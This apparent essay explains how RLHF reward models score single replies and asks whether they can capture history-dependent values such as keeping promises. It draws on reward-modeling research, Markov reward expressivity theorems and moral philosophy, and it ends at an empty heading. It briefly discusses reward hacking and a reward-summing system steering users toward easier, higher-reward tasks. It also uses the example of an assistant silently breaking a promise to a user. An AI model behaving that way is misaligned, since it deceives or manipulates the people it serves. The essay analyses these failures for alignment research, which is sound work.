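# Response-level preferences and history-dependent values in reward modeling

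## How a reward model scores a response, and what it means for a value to depend on history

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their replies. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on it for tasks where nobody can specify a good answer in advance, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Usually, a person reads one conversation and two candidate replies to it, then picks the reply they prefer. But some values that people expect an assistant to respect depend on more than a single reply. An assistant has a promise to keep only if it made one, perhaps forty messages earlier, and whether it treats its users fairly depends on how it answers all of them. Choices between single replies may not be able to teach such values, and whether they can depends heavily on details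 of the method.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Most later work builds on the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the team used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to fit a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and one reply and returns a single number. Finally, the first model generated new replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model limited the damage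 from over-optimizing the score.

In a conversation, the "prompt" is everything that came before the reply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each of the model's turns. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The transcript, or history, is everything said and done up to a given point, and the part of it that two compared replies share is their prefix. A response-level reward model takes a prefix x and one reply y and returns a score, r(x, y).

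Preference reward models no longer dominate training as they did in 2022. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report that programmatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are now the standard reward where they exist, and that language models grading against written rubrics have become an alternative for open-ended tasks. They still find preference models valuable for work such as counselling and creative writing, because these models can pick up qualities that are hard to write down. Good faith towards a user over a long conversation seems to be one of those qualities.

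### The Bradley-Terry model and one worked pair

Suppose a user and an assistant are preparing a report that includes a budget. Early on, the assistant writes, "I will tell you before I change the budget figures." Much later, the user asks it to finish the report, and one of the figures needs correcting. Reply A flags the change first, while Reply B changes the figure silently and hands over the finished text. A rater who has the promise in mind will probably choose A. In an otherwise identical transcript without the promise, the silent edit is acceptable, and some raters would prefer it because it saves the user a message.

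To turn such choices into scores, most reward models use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divide top and bottom by the numerator, we get

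P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a reply that three raters in four prefer should end up about 1.1 points ahead. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

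loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

In the budget example, the rater chose A, the flagged change, over B, the silent edit. If an untrained reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, the difference is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, here 0.62. If the scores later reach 2.0 and 0.0, the probability rises to 0.88, the loss falls to 0.13 and the gradient magnitude falls to 0.12. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same loss, because comparisons within one prefix depend only on score differences, which don't change when a constant (a prefix offset) is added to the scores of all its replies.

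### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step. The state is the situation in which the agent acts, and an action is what it does in that state. For a thermostat, the first example in Lambert's *Training Overview*, the state is the room's temperature and the actions are switching the heater on or off. An assistant's action is to send a reply.

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a whole conversation. Its probability is the probability of the opening state multiplied by the probabilities of every action under the policy and every new state that follows.

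A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of these rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards weighted less. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this framework to optimal control, where designers could assume that the same state and action always earn the same reward. They object that human preferences drift over time.

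RLHF applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to a simpler problem. In the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, the state is a prompt from a dataset, the action is the entire reply, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. Researchers call this a bandit problem because each episode ends after one action and one reward. In the budget report example, training therefore treats the turn with the promise and the turn with the edit as unrelated episodes. The assistant is rewarded for making the promise before anyone can tell whether it will keep it. The only connection between the two turns is the text of the promise, which appears in the prefix of the later one.

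Whether accounting for the promise requires a non-Markovian reward therefore depends on how the state is defined. If the state is only the user's latest message, it doesn't include the promise, so the reward would have to be non-Markovian, meaning that it also depends on earlier states and actions. If the state is the full transcript, it includes the promise, and a Markov reward can account for it. However, for a given set of states, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

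### Three claims behind the word "atomistic"

One may object that this way of scoring is atomistic because it values each piece of conduct alone. The objection can mean that a reply's score doesn't depend on the rival reply, that only individual replies are scored and never whole conversations, or that the earlier conversation doesn't affect the judgment.

The score does not depend on the rival reply because the function r(x, y) takes only one reply as input. The rater, however, compared two replies, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen reply is often just the better of the two and not a correct answer. Scoring each reply separately also means that the model cannot represent a cycle in which raters mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The three score differences must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

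Other designs do not score each reply independently. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several replies jointly and is more accurate on average than separate scoring. The gap can be large when general language models are used as judges. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), the small model Gemma-3-4B reached 66.6 per cent accuracy when it compared two replies directly and 37.6 per cent when it scored each alone. Joint scoring makes little difference for promises, though, because the fact that makes the silent edit wrong lies in the past, and a judge cannot learn it by seeing both replies without the history.

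The second claim, that scores go to single replies, is true of the standard method, but this follows from the choice of data, not the Bradley-Terry formula. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to whole conversations instead of single replies. They had noticed that common preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and longer pairs that differ only in the final turn. They added 31,000 pairs of simulated conversations to about 73,000 pairs of this sort. In the losing conversation of each simulated pair, they altered the assistant's instructions so that it gave weaker answers over several turns.

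A reward model trained on the mixture then picked the reply at each turn of new conversations. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the results better than those of a reward model trained without the added pairs. The same Gemini model had also simulated both sides of the added conversations, so its judgments are weaker evidence than human ones would be. The experiment does show that the mathematics allows a conversation-level preference, which is a judgment between two whole conversations.

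How a reward model is built settles very little about the remaining claim, that the earlier conversation is missing or ignored. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) explains that a standard reward model produces its score at the last token (word fragment) of the reply, and that the architecture lets this score depend on every token before it. The score can therefore depend on a promise made anywhere in the input, but the promise may not be in the input. Li and colleagues removed every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, from their training data, and a long session on a report would easily exceed that limit.

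A reward model may make little use of the context even when its input includes it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose among 16 candidate solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. On average, the chosen solutions were right 66.5 per cent of the time when the model's input included the problem statement and 66.1 per cent when the statement was deleted.

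This result is limited to models that estimate correctness, in a domain where a worked solution often repeats the essentials of the problem. Xu and colleagues also found that putting false numbers in the problem statement disturbed the scores more than deleting the statement did, so the statement had some influence when it was present.

A cleaner test keeps the replies fixed and changes what precedes them. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four replies in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then four new prompts per request, each making a different reply the right one. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four replies the same way every time, so it would put the right one first in exactly 25 per cent of cases and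 get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of 24 reward models reached 49 and 70 per cent on these two measures. So reward models do use context, but they often fail to use it correctly. This test also puts the deciding words in the prompt itself, where they are easier to use than at the far end of a long transcript.

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on longer conversations. The models predicted crowdworkers' choices somewhat better at the first exchange than at later ones, where accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the models can handle long inputs, but we can't conclude from it that they use the history. If most choices depend on the user's latest message, a model that ignores everything earlier will also predict them well.

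In the budget example, suppose raters favour the flagged change 88 per cent of the time after the promise and 38 per cent of the time without it, and the data contain both transcripts equally often. A reward model that uses the transcript can fit both rates, with score differences of 2.0 and −0.5. A history-blind model has to use one difference for both. Its best fit is a difference of about 0.5, which corresponds to the average rate of 63 per cent, so it scores the flagged change higher even without the promise, when most raters would not favour it.

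### Levels of a value, and what to ask of each case

A value is history-dependent if the same reply can satisfy it after one transcript and violate it after another. Keeping the promise about the budget figures is such a value, and a judge with the transcript can assess it from a single reply.

Whole conversations can differ in other ways. An assistant might make a promise and keep it, make a promise and break it, or never make one. Choosing between two final replies to the same transcript can compare the kept promise with the broken one, as in the worked pair above. The conversation without a promise diverges from the other two much earlier, so this kind of choice can't compare it with either.

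The third level is the policy across many conversations. A policy-level value concerns conduct that no single transcript shows, such as how often an assistant breaks its promises. For example, when Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on a preference reward model alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such opening is harmless, so a rater who sees one conversation has no reason to mark it down, even though its frequency across conversations is a fault.

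At each level, the training signal can represent the value if some assignment of scores to the reward model's inputs ranks the options correctly. The two score differences above show that this is possible for the budget promise, as long as the input includes the promise. The form r(x, y) allows for such context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction in philosophical terms between rewards that represent judgments in a specific context and rewards that represent a person's overall preferences. It accepts single-number rewards only for context-specific judgments, and only in systems with a narrow scope.

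Even if a reward model's scores could represent a value, the model may not learn it from the available data. To learn to reward keeping the budget promise, it needs comparisons in which the prefix contains a promise and only one of the two replies honours it. It also needs similar comparisons without the promise, or it may learn to favour flagged changes whether or not a promise was made. A dataset of short exchanges contains few comparisons of either kind.

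Finally, raters' choices may be a poor guide to the value. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Besides this noise, raters may miss that a promise was broken. A rater who has forgotten the opening of a long transcript may well choose a finished report over a reply that delays the work to ask about a figure. The user may also miss the edit and be pleased with the report. A reward model that fitted such choices perfectly would give the higher score to the response that broke the promise.

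## Why promises, gratitude and loyalty give reasons that come from the past

A user who never notices the silent edit has a correct report and nothing to complain about. If the assistant still did something wrong, the edit must have been wrong because the assistant had promised something else, not because of how things turned out. The promise gives a backward-looking reason, one that counts for or against an act because of something that has already happened, whatever the act brings about.

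### Duties that rest on earlier acts

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gave a classic defence of reasons that come from the past. He argued against G. E. Moore's theory that an act is right when no other available act would produce more good. Ross replied that people who keep a promise usually think "much more of the past than of the future". The act seems right to them because they promised, and they rarely add up its consequences first.

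Ross separated the two explanations by making the consequences almost equal. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. Moore's theory requires the second act. Ross thought that most people would keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He gave the same answer when the extra unit goes to A. Nobody else's interests are then at stake, so the promise alone must explain the answer. The budget example can also take this form, since the silent edit may suit the user slightly better than the interruption the assistant promised.

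Ross thought that other duties can outweigh a promise. For example, someone who has agreed to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the meeting to help the victims of an accident. Ross used the term "prima facie duty" for a consideration that settles what to do unless a weightier one opposes it. The duty to keep a promise still matters after a justified breach, because the person who missed the meeting owes the friend something to make up for it.

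Three of the duties on Ross's list rest on earlier acts. Fidelity rests on one's own promises, reparation on one's own wrongs, and gratitude on other people's services. Some promises are implicit. Ross suggested that merely entering a conversation carries an undertaking not to lie. Beneficence, by contrast, rests only on the good that one can still do. Ross offered no formula for weighing these duties against one another.

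His evidence was what thoughtful people believe after reflection. He admitted that he could not prove to a doubter that a promise creates a claim, and could only ask the doubter to reflect again.

Robert Nozick drew a similar contrast for property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under a current time-slice principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what now, while under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it. Suppose two towns have identical holdings, but in one the richest family stole its land. On a time-slice principle, the two distributions are equally just. Nozick pointed out that few people reason this way about prisoners, whose situation they judge partly by what the prisoners did. One can accept this distinction without accepting the libertarian theory he built on it.

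### Gratitude, loyalty and trust

People make promises in order to bind themselves, whereas a debt of gratitude is a side effect of someone's help. Someone might have to choose between helping a benefactor and helping a stranger who would gain just as much. If only the amount of good mattered, either choice would be equally good. Ross was sure that the choice matters, and the only relevant difference between the two people is that the benefactor helped earlier.

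Loyalty usually arises from more than a single favour. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship with someone for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for them that one has no reason to do for others. Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), stressed that a relationship such as friendship consists partly in a shared past. If a friend's wit and kindness were the only reasons to care about that friend, anyone wittier and kinder would have a better claim to the same concern.

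Loyalty also differs from present affection. Someone who has felt cool towards an old friend for months may still owe that friend a hospital visit, but doesn't owe one to a stranger they took a liking to this morning. Seana Shiffrin argues that people need promises to conduct their central relationships well, and that this need explains the force of promises better than social convention does.

Trust involves the past as well as the future, even though we trust people to do things later, and this distinguishes it from reliance. We rely on someone when we expect them to do something and plan around it. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If Kant had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

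Trust also involves some faith in the other person's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes one account in which a promise is an invitation to trust, and the duty to keep it arises when the other person accepts. Whether a failure betrays someone therefore depends on whether the agent invited their trust beforehand. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by him without being invited to, but the assistant had invited the user to count on a warning.

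### A promise nobody else knows about

The main alternative to Ross's view explains the duty to keep promises by the later benefits to people. Breaking a promise usually disappoints someone, weakens a useful practice and discourages others from cooperating. Philosophers test whether these effects fully explain the duty by considering a promise that could be broken without causing any of them.

The utilitarian philosopher Smart (1956) imagined a man who promises a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man could instead give the money to a hospital, which would do more good with it. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thought he should choose the hospital. Ross had earlier described two men dying alone together, one of whom can still keep a promise to the other. He was confident that the man still has a duty to keep it.

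One forward-looking defence of keeping promises is that it maintains general confidence in them. If keeping a promise strengthens that confidence by x and breaking it weakens confidence by y, Ross's comparison becomes 1,000 + x against 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise can produce more good. Ross answered that one can always imagine a larger immediate benefit from breaking it, say 1,000 + x + y + z. After subtracting y, breaking the promise still produces z more good than keeping it, so on this theory one should break it, however small z is. On the desert island, x and y are both zero, and breaking the promise produces more good by the original one unit.

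An appeal to future cooperation also fails here. Liberman (2020) attributes to David Hume the view that we have reason to keep promises because breaking them is bad for us and for our reputation. But the dead friend will have no further dealings with the survivor, and nobody else can hold the breach against the survivor.

Rawls (1955) agreed with Ross, as Salvatore (2015) recounts, that a broken promise may ruin a person's reputation without damaging the practice of promising. But in *Two Concepts of Rules*, he distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. Good consequences justify having the practice, but a person who has made a promise cannot justify breaking it by arguing that this would be best on the whole, just as a baseball batter cannot ask for a fourth strike on those grounds. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), this is because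 a practice with such an exception would be much less useful than the one we have.

On Rawls's view, the survivor must pay the jockey club simply because he promised. Rawls gives a forward-looking explanation of why a backward-looking reason should govern the act. Smart objected that such theories amount to rule worship, because they require people to follow a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

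Others, including Scanlon (1998) in *Promising*, see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations it disappoints. Roughly, on Scanlon's account, if A intentionally leads B to expect an act, knowing that B wants to be assured of it, and both understand this, then A must perform the act unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification.

The desert island case seems to be a problem for Scanlon only if the wrong consists in disappointing an expectation that someone still holds. The dead have no expectations, so the survivor would then be free to choose the hospital. But the conditions in Scanlon's principle concern what happened when the two men spoke, and the survivor did lead his friend to expect the gift. If that is enough to create a lasting duty, he still has it, and it rests on a past event. So an expectation theory supports the duty here only if it is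 backward-looking.

According to the Stanford entry, Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised a different difficulty for Scanlon. The dying man's best reason to expect the gift is that his friend now has a duty to make it. If the duty depends on the expectation, the explanation is circular. Their solution combines the two approaches. An existing practice of promising gives people a reason to believe promises, and breaking a promise wrongs the particular person who believed it.

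Smart's case doesn't settle on its own which of these theories is right. Liberman argues that all the popular ones have trouble explaining some promises. A utilitarian can also say that our reaction to the secret promise is a habit we formed from ordinary promises, where breaking one does harm.

Reward modelling can proceed without resolving much of this dispute. Even if the budget promise matters only because of what the user now expects, the transcript is usually the best evidence of those expectations, so a judge of replies needs the history on either view. The theories diverge when the past has no further effects, for example when the user has forgotten the promise and will never discover the edit. A reward based on the user's satisfaction then favours the silent edit, which is a mistake if Ross is right but may be correct on Smart's view.

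### Writing the past into the outcome

Someone who thinks outcomes determine what is right can still agree with Ross by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing. One starts from a moral theory's verdicts and looks for a ranking of outcomes in which the right act always has the best outcome.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host assigns them the most comfortable chair, yet unwilling to rush for it. The guest ends up in the same chair either way, so the preference must concern how they got there.

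The budget example shows what this adds. Suppose that flagging the change is better after the promise, while the silent edit is better without it. Suppose also that the promise itself has left no trace by the end. If value depends only on the end state, we need a function u with

u(flagged) > u(silent) after the promise, and u(silent) > u(flagged) without it.

No function can satisfy both, because the end states are the same in the two cases. A function U of the whole history has four cases to score instead of two, and the following values work:

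U(promise, flagged) = 1 and U(promise, silent) = 0;
U(no promise, flagged) = 0 and U(no promise, silent) = 1.

A preference must therefore cover whole histories, not just end states, to represent a reason that comes from the past, such as a promise. If someone wrote the promise down, the note would be part of the end state, and a preference over end states could take account of it. But the note is only evidence of the promise. The duty comes from having made the promise, so forging or burning a note doesn't change what anyone owes.

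Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), argued that one can consequentialize any plausible moral theory in this way. The ranking may have to differ from one agent to another. Many people think it wrong to break a promise to stop two strangers from breaking theirs, but a ranking that only counts broken promises favors doing so. If each agent has their own ranking, an agent's own breach can count as worse than two breaches by other people.

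In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown set limits on the method, arguing that consequentialism would be an empty label if every moral theory could count as a version of it. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must use a single ranking for all agents, which excludes Portmore's solution for promises. It must also provide a right act in every situation, which excludes theories that allow moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. Finally, its verdicts in different situations must all be consistent with that single ranking.

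The first limit matters little for a reward model, which scores only one assistant's replies and can treat that assistant's promises as special. The second limit has a counterpart in preference training. If an assistant has made two promises and cannot keep both, comparisons can show which breach is less bad but not that both replies are wrong, because they determine only the difference between the two scores. A later comparison can still favour an apology, since the breach is then part of the transcript.

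How a reward function accounts for the past also affects what an agent has reason to do. An agent that gets a point for every promise it keeps can gain by making many easy promises, while an agent that loses a point for every promise it breaks is safest making none. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a general form of this problem, in which a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer its user towards contexts with higher rewards, for instance by persuading them to ask for easier tasks.

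### The argument against preference training

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, a paper mainly about AI companions, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) draw on the philosophy of relationships to argue that preference optimization "cannot represent relational ethics at all". Their first reason is that obligations are not preferences. A preference is what a user would choose if asked, while a relational obligation arises from how a system works, often without anyone choosing it. Their second reason is that raters compare single outputs, whereas a user's attachment to a companion grows over weeks or months. On their view, no pair of replies captures that growth.

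The first reason shows that training on preferences cannot represent obligations, but only if people's choices carry information solely about what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives grounds to doubt this. Annotators usually judge whether a reply meets a standard such as truthfulness or harmlessness, so their choices are data about that standard. An annotator who would personally enjoy the silent edit can still choose the flagged change because the assistant promised it. That choice is evidence of an obligation, even though the obligation is not a preference.

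Some of the duties Pasandi and Pasandi propose fall outside any ranking of replies. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed its romantic features without notice, and users reported grief. Pasandi and Pasandi argue that companies should have to support users through such changes. Scores for the chatbot's replies cannot represent this duty, because it falls on the company and concerns changes to the product.

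Their second reason holds only if a preference pair must consist of single outputs. The whole-conversation pairs of Li and colleagues are a counterexample, and a rater could in principle compare two records covering several months. These records would be slow to collect and might miss much of the harm, since a user's growing isolation happens largely outside the chat. The argument is therefore strong against the usual data, but it does not justify the words "at all". Pasandi and Pasandi regard preference training as a useful complement to their approach because it governs what a system says at a given moment.

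*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* claims that Markov rewards cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise unless designers build the relevant history into the state. A full transcript includes that history, so the objection applies when the promise is missing from the input, such as when the assistant made it in an earlier conversation.

The same paper accepts that a utility function over whole sequences can express such a desire, but it warns that when any such function is allowed, even an agent that does nothing maximises one. A function can therefore fit behaviour without helping to predict it. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. This could be because the person likes apples more than oranges, or because the person has a utility function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both explanations fit the observation, but the second doesn't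 help predict what the person will buy on the next shopping trip.

Consequentializing shows only that some function of the history gives the right verdicts, and a reward model still has to learn that function. Ross thought that people first recognise the duty to keep particular promises and then, on reflection, grasp the general principle. A reward model also starts from particular cases, but many functions fit them, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not itself favour the one that matches Ross's principle.

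In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection. A preference ordering records what someone chooses but not why, and they argue that it cannot include the reasons "without impractically large state spaces". They say AI systems should be able to distinguish norms, such as keeping promises, from tastes and passing fads. Their objection holds only if reasons matter in addition to the ranking.

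That premise is plausible when a system handles new cases. Two reward models could both favour keeping promises, one by responding to the promise and the other by responding to signs that the user would be upset by a breach. If users would discover every breach in the training data, the two models could assign identical scores to all of it. Their scores would differ on the desert island case and on a budget edit that the user will never notice. Comparisons can distinguish the two models only if they include breaches that the user would not discover and the raters know about the promise.

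## Moving always in the same direction: a task no Markov reward can express

We could rank the four cases of the budget example with a function of the whole history, but not with a function of the end state. Reinforcement learning normally uses a sum of Markov rewards, which falls between the two. Making the promise would earn one reward and the later edit another, so perhaps their sum could rank the four cases.

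In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks for which Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" fails if rewards must be Markov. The hypothesis, which many researchers have assumed, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal.

### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice gives him. They define a task without mentioning rewards, since otherwise a reward could express every task by definition.

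Bob acts in an environment with finitely many states and actions and a fixed starting state. Alice's reward is Markov and may also depend on the next state. A policy here picks one action for each state, and its value is the expected sum of rewards from that starting state, with later rewards discounted.

The simplest definition of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower value. A looser criterion lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

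Alice can also define a task by ordering policies, which allows finer grades than acceptable and unacceptable. Or she can order trajectories of a fixed length, which ranks what Bob actually did. For example, she might prefer that Bob reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or otherwise that he reach a subgoal in under twenty.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express in it. The theorem does not imply that every environment has such a task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as if it did, at least for sets of acceptable policies, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, a policy is a single action, and Alice can single out any set of actions by giving one point for each of them and none for the rest.

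### Straight lines and loops on a grid

Suppose Bob moves around a grid and the state is his position. The task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down.

To see why no Markov reward expresses this task, suppose Bob may start in any cell. If "always right" and "always up" both have the highest value, then moving right and moving up are both best actions in every cell. Bob can therefore zigzag, moving right in one cell and up in the next, and get as much value as he would by moving in a straight line. Alice cannot prevent this by lowering the reward for moving up in some cells, because that would also lower the value of "always up".

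The looser criterion doesn't help. If "always up" is worth less than the best policy, Bob can improve on it by changing his action in one cell. The new policy is worth more than "always up", but it is unacceptable because it turns in that cell.

In a blog post about the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use a variant that works from a fixed starting cell. Bob must go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both acceptable policies pass through every cell of the loop, so both directions would have to be best in every cell, and Bob would do just as well by moving back and forth. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way Bob was already going, which can't be determined from his position. If the state also included his last move, Alice could reward him for repeating it.

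### Using each action exactly once

Abel and colleagues prove the theorem with a smaller example. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. V12 is the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and the other three values are named the same way. The policies with values V12 and V21 are acceptable, and those with values V11 and V22 are not.

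In the simplest version, the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Let x1 and x2 be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, y1 and y2 the rewards in the second, and w the weight that discounting gives the second state relative to the first. Up to a common factor,

V12 = x1 + w·y2 and V21 = x2 + w·y1;
V11 = x1 + w·y1 and V22 = x2 + w·y2.

Each line contains every reward exactly once, so

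V12 + V21 = V11 + V22.

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. For example, suppose w = 1 and the agent gets one point for action 1 in the first state and one point for action 2 in the second. The first acceptable policy then earns 2, but the other earns 0, which is less than the 1 that each unacceptable policy earns.

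The same equation holds for the total rewards of single two-step trajectories, so the example covers all three kinds of task. Abel and colleagues add that no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor and however the actions affect the next state.

Suppose instead that the agent must use action 1 at least once, so that only V22 belongs to an unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for each use of action 1 gives values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which meets the looser criterion. This works because a sum can count good actions, although it cannot make one action good only in combination with another. No Markov reward can meet the stricter criterion, because if three of the values are equal, the equation forces the fourth to equal them.

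The budget promise requires such a combination. Only two of its four cases are acceptable: flagging after the promise and editing silently without it. These differ at both steps, so the example has the same structure as the two-state task. If the state at the later turn does not record the promise, a bonus for flagging applies whether or not the assistant promised, and a bonus for promising does not change which edit is better.

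### Testing whether a task is expressible

Alice can use linear programming instead of finding an argument like this for every task. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times Bob takes a particular action in a particular state. Alice can calculate the weights, so only the rewards are unknown, and each requirement that one policy be worth more than another is a linear inequality. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

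For a set of acceptable policies, the test also considers their neighbours, which are unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbour to be worth less by at least a margin ε, and then makes ε as large as possible. If the best ε is positive, the rewards express the task. In the two-state example, both unacceptable policies are neighbours, and the requirements are

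V11 + ε ≤ V12 and V22 + ε ≤ V21.

Adding them gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the task fails.

Checking the neighbours is enough because Bob can turn any policy into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in one state. A series that started at an acceptable policy and ended outside the set would have to pass through a neighbour, which is worth less, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through a neighbour before entering the set, so the unacceptable policy is worth no more than that neighbour. Checking only the neighbours saves a lot of work, since four states and three actions give 81 policies, but only eight differ from any given policy in one state.

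Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, typically in an environment with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly all settings, some of the sampled tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks was higher under the looser criterion and fell as the acceptable policies became more different.

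So inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they arise in practice. People do not choose tasks by drawing policies at random, and Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to their small environments. The test may be more useful as a diagnostic. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, the same group suggests using it to find out when the state description leaves out something the task needs.

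### The axiom that a promise violates

These examples show that some tasks fail, but they don't give a general condition for success. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, provide one. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Their first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

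- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms correspond to a utility function u, which gives every history a number so that better lotteries have higher expected utility. This function may depend on the history in any way at all. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, restricts it. If the same event t comes before two histories A and B, the difference between their utilities may only shrink or stay the same, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends on t alone:

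u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r represents them, with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Let A be the flagged change and B the silent edit. When t is the promise, flagging is better, so the left side of the fifth axiom is positive. When t is an opening without the promise, the left side is negative. Since γ(t) cannot be negative, u(A) − u(B) would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second, although A and B are the same in both. These preferences therefore violate the fifth axiom. They need not violate the other four, because the scores of 1 and 0 we gave the four histories earlier form a utility function.

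Bowling and colleagues also relate their axiom to a simpler "memoryless" axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022. The memoryless axiom says that A is at least as good as B exactly when "t, then A" is at least as good as "t, then B". Given the first four axioms, the two conditions are equivalent if γ(t) may be any nonnegative number. A promise is a clear exception to the memoryless axiom, because its purpose is to change which later act is better.

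The axiom is violated only if the later observations omit the promise. If they include it, a flagged change after the promise and one without it are different events, and the axiom allows them to have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can enlarge the state in this way to handle rewards that would otherwise not be Markov.

### When the state is the whole transcript

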